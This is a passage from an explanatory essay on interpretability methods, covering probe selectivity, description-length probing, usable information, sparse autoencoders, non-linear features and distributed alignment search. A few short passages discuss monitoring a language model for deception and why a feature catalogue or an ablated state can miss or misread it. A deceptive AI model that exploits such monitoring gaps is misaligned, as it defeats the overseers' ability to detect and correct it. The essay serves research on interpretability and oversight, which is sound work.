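The large hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real tags, but the probe memorised far more of the random ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, switches off random parts of it during training. It did not help, and selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags.

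Selectivity can also change conclusions about the network, such as which layer better represents parts of speech. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is clearly higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may only reflect how easily a probe can recognise individual words there.

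Random tags are an unusual standard, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objected that in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best model for such a task purely memorises. Selectivity therefore measures one way a probe can succeed by itself, through memorisation, and it can mislead when applied to other kinds of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts grammar by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

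Researchers can design a control for a shortcut only if they have thought of that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying from early positions in the reasoning succeeded more often than copying from late ones, so a probe might have learned only to recognise the position. For one control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B, so position cannot be the whole explanation.

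### The cost of sending the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a cost in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, so she sends him a probe, along with whatever he needs to correct its predictions. The total length of her message is

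L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ for activation hᵢ. A label with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one that the probe is certain of costs nothing.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels, half of each kind. Without a probe, sending them takes 1,000 bits. A probe that takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 100 bits of corrections reduces the total to 150. A lookup table that memorises every label needs no corrections, but listing its answers takes 1,000 bits, so it saves nothing despite its perfect accuracy.

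Voita and Titov estimated the total in two ways. The *variational code* charges for the probe's weights directly and charges less for weights that don't have to be precise. In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first t₁ labels (0.1% of them in the experiments) without a model, and both sides then train the same probe on what Bob has received. She uses this probe to encode the next block of labels, they train again on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, the length is

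L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | activations, probe trained so far).

This code is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

They then repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths here are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
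| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags still needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and depths at this layer. The random tags had the higher accuracy with eight of them but never had the shorter code. Unlike selectivity, code length doesn't require a search for a suitably small probe, because it already accounts for the probe's size. The variational method also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. For layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

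The separation was less clear when they compared trained and random networks. When they replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the variational code grew from 209,000 to 273,000 bits. For coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the two codes ranked the networks differently at layer 2. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits against 56,800), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55,000 against 65,000). So code length is steadier than accuracy, but small differences in it can depend on how one measures the probe's complexity.

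### Information for a limited reader

Also in 2020, Xu, Zhao and colleagues changed the definition of information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The paper starts with the example of an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. Shannon's theory allows unlimited computing power, which could decrypt the message, so in that theory the encrypted text contains as much information about the plans as the plain text does. But it contains practically none for anyone with an ordinary computer.

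They therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear ones:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the average number of bits per label that the best decoder in V needs when given X, calculated like the second term of Alice's message. H_V(Y | ∅) is the average when the decoder is given no input. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

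If all four corners of the square are equally likely, the activation carries 1 bit of Shannon information about the diagonal labelling. The best linear decoder can only assign probability 1/2 to each answer, so the linearly usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The two-neuron step described above lets a linear decoder separate the answers, which raises the usable information to 1 bit, although no such step can increase the Shannon information.

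With a limited family of decoders, layers can therefore differ in usable information even when they all contain the same Shannon information, so it again makes sense to ask which layer contains the most about grammar. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a strongly non-linear code can be rich in total information and poor in usable information. Limiting the family also helps in practice, because the limits Xu and colleagues prove on the error in estimating usable information from a sample are tighter for simpler families.

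However, the amount now depends on V, and the theory doesn't specify which V to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", which is close to what Searle held about computation. A defender can reply that V is at least chosen before any meaning is known. Once someone has chosen linear decoders, the number of bits those decoders can extract is a fact about the network, and it may well be zero.

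### Choosing between simplicity and accuracy

All three methods reward simple decoders, but none of them determines how much accuracy a researcher should give up for simplicity. Pimentel and colleagues showed in *Pareto Probing* that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough on its own. A researcher who considers only accuracy would choose the most powerful probe possible, and its score would reflect the sentence more than the network. When only simplicity counts, the language model BERT does worse than a representation that just records which word is present, with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. A very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which this representation provides in the form that is easiest to use. In their experiments, even random representations usually beat BERT by this standard.

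They also criticised description length. To measure the description length of a probe's weights, one has to decide beforehand which weights count as likely and therefore get short descriptions, and one can choose them to favour almost any probe. For example, a code could treat the weights of one complicated decoder as the default and describe them in a single bit.

One proposal is to report the whole trade-off between a probe's simplicity and its accuracy. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The researcher trains probes of many complexities on each representation and plots the best accuracy at each level of complexity. If one representation's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better regardless of how much weight the researcher gives to simplicity. If the curves cross, which representation is better depends on that weight.

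A curve still needs a measure of complexity for its horizontal axis. Pimentel and colleagues' measures include a penalty on the size of a linear probe's weight matrix and how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels. On part-of-speech tagging, fastText could look better than BERT with either kind of measure, even though it gives a word the same representation in every sentence. They attributed this to the task, because the part of speech of most words can be identified without context. BERT did far better when the probe had to work out the full grammatical structure of each sentence.

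In tests on the largest Pythia model, the simplest alignment maps succeeded only later in training, which revealed the same kind of trade-off. Sutter and colleagues remark that the earlier debate about probes never settled how to balance complexity against accuracy.

### How little linearity can rule out

Even a strict limit on form may leave a decoder a great deal of freedom. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, studied how many labellings a boundary of limited flexibility can reproduce. For N points in d dimensions and a flat boundary through the origin, the number is

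C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)],

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The points have to be in *general position*, which means that they don't line up in special ways. As Cover and Efron note, the count is then exact, whatever the points are.

A boundary that need not pass through the origin has one more adjustable number, which counts as an extra dimension. The square therefore has N = 4 and d = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as we found by hand. For the cube, the formula gives 128, but the true number is 104 because the four corners of each face lie in one plane.

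For 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, the sum includes every term from "999 choose 0" to "999 choose 999". These terms add up to 2⁹⁹⁹, so C = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is the number of possible labellings. A linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of these activations, including honest against deceptive, texts written on a Tuesday against the rest, or the results of 1,000 coin tosses.

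The limit starts to matter when there are about twice as many examples as dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary through the origin can fit exactly half of all labellings of 8,192 examples. At 10,000 examples, the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* puts the share below one in 10⁷⁰. Hewitt and Liang's probes had about 950,000 training words in 1,024 dimensions, so linearity restricted them severely. It barely restricted the nationality probe, which had 216 texts in 2,560 dimensions.

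The direction is also far from unique when there are few examples. Any vector perpendicular to all 1,000 training activations can be added to the probe's weights without changing its training predictions, and these vectors span at least 3,096 dimensions. A penalty on large weights removes this addition, but the penalty is a convention the researcher chooses and doesn't come from the network. Only held-out cases can show whether the resulting direction works beyond the training data, and they test it only along the dimensions in which they vary.

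### Directions learned without labels

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, uses no labels, so it has no freedom to fit them. It grew out of work on sparse coding in the 1990s and, as Barez and colleagues recount, had been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. It is based on *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If only a few features are active at a time, they interfere little.

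A basic SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, and the decoder part rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z determines how much of it goes into the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

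loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ zⱼ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that keeps most entries of z at 0, and λ sets its strength. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries smaller. Some newer versions have no penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

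The entries of z are named afterwards. For each entry, a researcher collects the texts on which it is highest and looks for what they have in common. A person, or more often another language model, then writes a short description such as "Arabic text". Someone can check the description by using it alone to predict where the entry will be active in new texts.

The directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are fixed without labels, and the researcher chooses the SAE's form beforehand. The names given to the directions are not independent of meaning in either way, because whoever writes them is looking for a meaning. A decoding scheme has to return a meaning, so an SAE without names is only part of a decoding scheme. The directions also may not be the ones the network uses, and repeated training runs do not always find the same set.

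The penalty also builds in an assumption about features. Suppose a network represents the person of a verb (first, second or third) and its tense (past, present or future) with six perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation for a verb in the second person and the past tense is the sum of two of them. An SAE with these six directions needs two entries of 1, which add 2λ to the loss. If the dictionary instead had a direction for "second person past", halfway between the two, a single entry of 1.41 would rebuild the activation equally well and add only 1.41λ. With nine such combinations, the SAE would have a lower loss than with the six directions that the network uses.

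Barez and colleagues list related problems, including feature splitting, among the known failures of SAEs. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate direction for every activation in the training data. Such a dictionary would be perfectly sparse and accurate, but it would again be a lookup table.

### Circles, helices and onions

Limiting decoders to single directions makes sense only if the network's features are single directions. Sutter and colleagues cite several recent studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

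The best-known exception is the circle. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. If day k lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

then moving on by two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a full turn, and the day after Sunday is automatically Monday. No single direction can represent this order, because a line has two ends.

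Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the other six, so a linear probe for each day could be perfectly accurate. The researcher would have seven correct labels, but the probes' accuracy would not show her that the days form a cycle.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports something similar for numbers. In three language models with six to eight billion parameters, the representation of a number resembles a helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and pairs of other coordinates trace circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For instance, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with period 10, which is useful for working out the last digit of a sum.

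Circles and helices are counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a single direction. They still fit the broader definition of the linear representation hypothesis, because a circle lies in a plane and this helix lies in a nine-dimensional subspace. A linear map can isolate either one but doesn't reveal its shape.

Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state, are a harder case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained some of them to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence and distinguished the positions by the size of the numbers in their state, which the paper compares to the layers of an onion.

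A one-number state is enough to show why a linear decoder fails here. Suppose each of two items is +1 or −1, and the state is the first item plus half the second.

| First item | Second item | State |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 |

The sign of the state gives the first item. But the second item alternates from row to row, so no threshold separates its two values. Finding it requires reading the first item, subtracting it, and checking the sign of what remains. Larger networks in the same study used separate linear subspaces, so the onion may be a solution for networks short of space. These results show that training can produce a code that no linear decoder can read, but not that large language models store anything this way.

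Widening the definition of a feature to include planes, helices and onions can save the hypothesis, but each extension also widens the class of decoders a researcher may use. If she may add a new shape whenever the old ones fail, she is choosing the decoder's form after seeing the result, and limiting that form no longer answers the sceptic's argument.

### Whether every meaning has a direction

The weak version of the feature hypothesis is that networks represent *some* properties as directions, and the evidence for it is good. A much stronger version is that everything a network computes consists of directions, each with one meaning that people can understand. Some AI safety plans depend on the strong version. If a complete catalogue of features were possible, developers could check it for dangerous ones.

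Limiting the decoder's form may not be enough, even if SAEs work well, because a direction may have a clear role in a computation without representing anything in the input. For example, a network might count how many times it has repeated a step, as a program does when it repeats a step ten times. Collecting the texts on which this count is highest would not reveal what it is for.

A system can also behave as if it followed a rule that no part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that the designer of a rival program criticised because it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicted the program's play, but no line of the program stated that rule. The tendency came from many other rules working together. If a network's behaviour arises in the same way, a probe or an SAE will find no direction for the rule, however well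 either works.

There is an argument that a network must do some things without representing the rules for them. Suppose a network moves a knight correctly because one of its states represents the rule for knights. Some other part of the network then has to apply that rule. If that part needed a represented rule of its own, another part would have to apply that one, and so on without end. At some point, the network must do the right thing because of how it is built. This doesn't establish which abilities work that way, and important ones may well have directions that researchers can find.

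This difference matters in practice to a developer who monitors a model for deception. A direction that reliably accompanies deception would be useful to her even if the strong hypothesis is false. But if she searches a large catalogue of features and finds none for deception, she cannot conclude that the model won't deceive, because its deception might come from many harmless-looking parts working together.

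## The view that the network's own use of a state fixes how to read it

Limiting a probe to simple rules restricts the researcher's decoder, but the network may still not use what that decoder finds. The network's own layers also act as decoders. Each layer responds to only some aspects of the activation it receives, and the network's output depends on those aspects. On this view, the later layers determine what a state means, so the system fixes the decoder, and a researcher's decoder is correct if it reads the state as those layers do.

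### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on recordings of brain activity, much as interpretability researchers train probes on activations. Neuroscientists often take the ability to decode information from a pattern of neural activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named this inference the *decoder's dictum* and argued that the dictum is false.

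Defenders of linear classifiers treat them as a stand-in for the brain's own decoding, since a single neuron can combine its inputs in roughly the same way. Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible, but object that they are also "informationally greedy", because training will make them exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

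For example, most cells in the brain area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, the primary visual cortex. Yet in one brain-imaging study, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Someone who relied on decodability would have wrongly picked V1 as the area specialized for motion. A failure to decode can also mislead. Single neurons in some face-sensitive areas of the macaque brain strongly represent whose face the animal sees, but researchers could not decode this from scans of the same areas.

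Part of the problem is that the brain scanner blurs the activity of many neurons together. Researchers can avoid this in artificial networks by recording every value exactly, but a classifier can still pick up information that the network itself doesn't use.

One could also require the decoded information to predict behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues think a correlation with behaviour is still too weak, since a brain area can carry information that merely accompanies what the brain uses elsewhere. They prefer to derive a specific prediction from a psychological model, such as that people should take longer to classify an object when the evidence lies close to the boundary between two categories. In two studies, reaction times got longer as brain activity came closer to the classifier's boundary.

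### Removing what the probe found

Researchers can test an artificial network more directly by removing a unit (*ablation*) and measuring how much worse the network performs. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, studied ablation in four image-recognition networks. Linear probes identify highly selective units, such as those that respond mainly to one class of image, as the most important. Ablating these units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. For groups of units, a measure that combined selectivity with average activity predicted the loss in performance better.

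However, a network may use a unit even if removing it barely reduces overall performance. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing a unit selective for beds barely affected overall accuracy but greatly damaged the recognition of bed-related classes. Removing a single unit may also have almost no effect because other units carry the same information, as happened in the language model of *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026). The paper recommends removing a whole direction instead, which takes the feature out of every unit at once.

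*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) sorted directions from a sparse autoencoder into those that mattered to both a probe and a language model and those that mattered only to the probe. When the researchers removed a set of 16 shared directions, the model changed its true/false answer on 90 of 800 statements, in 86 cases from true to false. However, the paper reports that a direction's agreement with the probe does not by itself predict its effect on the model's behaviour.

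### Content from the consumer

Philosophers have long argued that what a state represents depends on what the rest of the system does with it. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*. When a honeybee dances in the hive, other bees watch the dance and use it to choose where to fly. Their flight normally succeeds only if there is nectar where they go, so the dance represents the location of the nectar. Suppose bees also danced faster on warm days. A scientist could decode the temperature from the dance, but the dance would not represent temperature if the other bees made no use of the difference in speed.

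Nicholas Shea puts less weight on the consumer alone. In his theory, a state represents something if it has an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and internal processes use that relation to perform a task. Natural selection, learning or a similar process must have stabilised the task. For an artificial network, training supplies a natural candidate for such a task, since it optimises an explicit objective.

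The consumer also matters for the format of a representation. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that affect the operations using it. An activation may vary in 4,096 dimensions, but if later layers respond to only 50 of them, a decoder that reads the other 4,046 is reading variation the network doesn't use.

### Harding's three criteria

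Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into conditions that researchers can test on a network. Activations represent a property, in the context of a task, if they meet three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations bear information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property incorrectly.

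The last criterion is there because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state can misrepresent a part of speech. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if it *is* so. Representation therefore has to involve more than information in Dretske's sense. However, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

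*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the criteria to a small circuit for the earlier task with two pairs of items. The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. A₁ and A₂ stand for two shapes, and A₃ and A₄ stand for two facial expressions. The variable B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, B₂ is 1 if the expressions match, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

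Three facts support the claim that B₂ represents whether the two faces have the same expression. B₂ carries information about this, because its value is 1 exactly when the expressions match. The circuit uses the information, since C is correct only if B₂ is. B₂ can also misrepresent. Suppose the shapes match and both faces are smiling, so B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. If an experimenter forces B₂ to 0, B₂ has the value for differing expressions even though the expressions match, and C wrongly becomes 0.

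### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows in advance whether a trained network has a variable like B₂, or where it is. *Finding Alignments between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to look for such variables. The method starts from a hypothesis about what the network computes and then searches for where the network computes it, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

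Their simplest example is a network that answers "yes" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the answer is "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. These formulas rotate the inputs by 20°, so each neuron mixes the two. DAS proceeds as follows.

1. **Hypothesise an algorithm.** Here, the algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, and then checks whether both are 1.
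2. **Work out what swaps should do.** Take (0, 1) as the input that receives a value and (1, 1) as the one that supplies it. If the algorithm runs on (0, 1) but takes its first variable from (1, 1), both variables are 1 and the answer is "yes".
3. **Learn a rotation.** The computer rotates both activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. It compares the answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network's own weights do not change.
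4. **Score the result.** The score is the IIA over all the swaps.

The activations for the two inputs are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Without a rotation, swapping the first neuron's value from the second input into the first gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network wrongly answers "no". A rotation by −20° turns the activations into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, and the network answers "yes". There are 16 ways to pair a receiving input with a supplying one. The swap without a rotation fails only in this case, so its IIA is 94%, compared with 100% for the swap with the rotation.

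Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to a network that had learned the task with two pairs. They compared three hypotheses about what its first layer computes, using a layer of 16 neurons and eight coordinates for the swaps. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Hypothesised variables | IIA with learned rotation | Best IIA with groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
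| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Which item comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Looking only at groups of neurons would have given much weaker evidence that the network computes whether each pair matches. The scores are for the swaps used in training and come from the best of three runs. However, the same procedure failed to find the identity of the first item, so a rotation cannot produce just any variable in this layer.

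Rotations are a limited safeguard. On small networks with random weights, DAS could not raise the IIA above chance. It could when the layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a wide random layer has more accidental structure to exploit. The experimenter also has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the need to choose the number of coordinates by learning it along with the rotation, and applies the method to the language model Alpaca.

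### No computation without abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the theory behind DAS to answer the philosophical question of when a system runs a program. Their answer has two parts. A *constructive abstraction* groups a system's variables and leaves out some of their differences, so that interventions on the groups have the effects the simpler model predicts. A *translation* re-expresses the system's variables in an invertible way, as the alignment maps described earlier do.

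They first describe a hand-built network that needs no translation. Its first layer has four neurons:

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The first two neurons are equal only if x₁ = x₂, so together they correspond to B₁, and the last two correspond to B₂ in the same way. When the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the neurons are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the answer is "no". If we replace the first two neurons' values with those from an input where x₁ = x₂, the neurons become 0, 0, 0, 0 and the answer changes to "yes", as it does in the circuit when B₁ changes to 1.

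The lower scores for groups of neurons suggest that training rarely produces such a tidy network. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a translation before the grouping. Their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", is that a system implements a computation only if that computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. This necessary condition does not limit which translations are allowed.

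### A circuit that fits only after recoding

They use a second circuit with the same four inputs to show why the missing limit matters. The variable D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D₂. No part of this circuit compares the second pair separately, and D₁ has no effect on the output.

It still implements the first circuit under the following translation: B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal.

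| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, C is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal, as the first circuit requires. Each combination of D₁ and D₂ also maps to a different combination of B₁ and B₂, so the translation loses no information.

The contrivance appears when someone intervenes on the circuits. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, both circuits answer "no". Setting B₁ to 1 in the first circuit changes the answer to "yes", but setting D₁ to 1 in the second leaves it at "no", because the output only copies D₂. To get a "yes" from the second circuit, the experimenter must also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the last two inputs, which means adding the comparison she is trying to show the circuit makes.

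Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that this case meets all three of Harding's criteria. The vehicle of the representation is then an operation that an experimenter could perform on the circuit, rather than a variable or a set of activations. A ban on non-linear decoders would exclude the translation, because B₂ labels the combinations of D₁ and D₂ in the diagonal pattern that no straight line can separate. But the principle does not provide a justification for such a ban.

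### Generalisation as an answer to triviality

Sutter and colleagues prove that the problem in this example is general. If any translation is allowed, a network that meets their theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that their principle has this consequence, but reply in part that it is less damaging than it sounds.

They rely on an account of explanation associated with the philosopher James Woodward, according to which a good explanation identifies what we could change to make the outcome different. The proof of the theorem does this by showing how to control the network through concepts such as "same shape", changing one variable while the others stay as they are. If the aim is to explain only a single, completely specified behaviour, they find it hard to see what more to demand. But they add that some of the interventions may be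 too complex to find or carry out, and Sutter and colleagues did fail to find some of them in their experiments.

On their account, it seems wrong to say that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm because we usually also want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. Researchers observe only a sample of a system's behaviour, and nobody can list every instance of a task such as recognising sameness.

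Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, B₂ represented at most the sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

If the arrows arrive as 0s and 1s, both circuits as drawn give the right answer, so they do not differ on this test. The difference must lie in how a real system takes in new items. A system that compares the second pair separately might only have to extend that comparison to arrows, whereas one that computes the answer from all four items at once might have to learn many new combinations. This is presumably why Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we need to know how a system learns, and not only which algorithms we can map onto it.

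They therefore look for translations native to the way the system works. If a variable of the algorithm corresponds to something the system relies on, new inputs are more likely to affect it in the right way. They suggest that this could justify linear maps for neural networks, citing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate variables in language models that helped to predict the models' behaviour on altered tasks. For example, one alteration changed the currency from dollars to Turkish lira in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers. Training may also favour compact algorithms, because a general method can be described more briefly than a long list of memorised cases.

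This is a better answer to the sceptic than a ban on complicated maps, because it explains what is wrong with them. The non-linear maps that scored perfectly on untrained language models failed when the test sentences contained new names, so they were no guide to new cases. A developer could apply the same standard to rival decoders without first deciding which meaning she wants to find.

This answer, however, requires someone to decide which new cases belong to the same task, and arrows seem to belong only because we already describe the task as recognising sameness. The test also comes after a researcher has a decoder and a hypothesis, so she can use it to justify her choice of decoder but not to make that choice. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, so researchers would have to discover it for each kind of system.

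### What use leaves open

Even when a network clearly uses a state, more than one meaning may fit that use. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found such a case in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The hypothesised algorithm has a variable for whether the original word implies its replacement. DAS found a set of coordinates in layer 9 that matched this variable with an IIA of 1.00.

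They then searched for a second rotation within those coordinates and found one that split them almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The coordinates that had seemed to represent "a taxi is a car" therefore recorded the two words, "taxi" and "car", from which later layers could compute the relation. In the network for the two pairs, the same kind of search for an item's identity scored only about 0.51, so that network does seem to store whether the items match and not the items themselves.

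More detailed interventions resolved the question about BERT, but they help less when two properties of the world occur together. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a person deciding whether to eat an apple, with a brain response that might represent its ripeness. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and the rest are green, the response might represent colour instead. Stimulating it could make the person eat the apple whichever property it represents. Pohl and colleagues recommend using apples that can be green when ripe, so that the experiment varies the inputs as well as the brain response. The same ambiguity applies to a deception monitor, because removing the state it reads might stop a model's false answers whether that state represents an intention to deceive or role-playing.

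The circuit for the two pairs shows that the later use of a state may not be enough to decide even between opposite meanings. The circuit's output depends only on whether B₁ and B₂ are equal, so the last step would work just as well if 1 meant "different" in both variables instead of "same". The earlier part of the circuit rules this reading out, because it sets B₂ to 1 when A₃ and A₄ match. But to conclude that B₂ is about faces, we also need to know that A₃ and A₄ stand for facial expressions. Geiger, Harding and Icard openly assume this from the start, to set aside the question of how inputs and outputs get their meanings. Without that assumption, the same circuit could equally well be comparing arrows or currencies.

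## The view that relations among states fix their meanings

The circuit for the two pairs fits so many readings partly because it has so few states. A larger system fits fewer readings. Suppose someone erases the names from a table of distances between twenty European cities. Anyone with an atlas could restore them, because only one way of assigning the names fits all the distances. On the structural view of meaning, the states of a brain or a network are like the cities in this table. What a state represents depends on how similar it is to each of the others, so nobody has to specify its meaning separately.

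Part of the view's appeal comes from an argument about consciousness. A brain state can hardly be an experience of a red square under one decoder and of a green triangle under another, unlike the bit string that could be an image or a recording. Lässig concludes that something inside the brain must rule out the other readings, and suggests that relations among brain states do so. The argument assumes that brain states alone determine experience, which Lässig acknowledges is controversial.

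### Identifying scrambled neurons

Lässig tested the idea on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network takes an image of 784 pixels, passes it through two layers of 50 neurons and ends in ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig trained 1,000 networks in the standard way and another 1,000 with 20% dropout in the middle layers. A further 1,000 were left untrained, with their random starting weights.

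The order of the ten output neurons normally reveals which digit each one stands for, so Lässig shuffled it. That left only each neuron's 50 incoming weights. For each of the 45 pairs of neurons, Lässig calculated the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

An example with invented numbers shows how similarities can identify neurons. Suppose that in networks whose neurons we can already name, the neurons for 4 and 9 have a similarity of 0.6, those for 9 and 1 have 0.3, and those for 4 and 1 have 0.2. In a shuffled network, neurons A and C have a similarity of 0.62, A and B have 0.28, and B and C have 0.19. These values match best if the pair A and C corresponds to 4 and 9, and the pair A and B to 9 and 1. Since A is in both pairs, it must be the neuron for 9, which makes C the neuron for 4 and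 B the neuron for 1.

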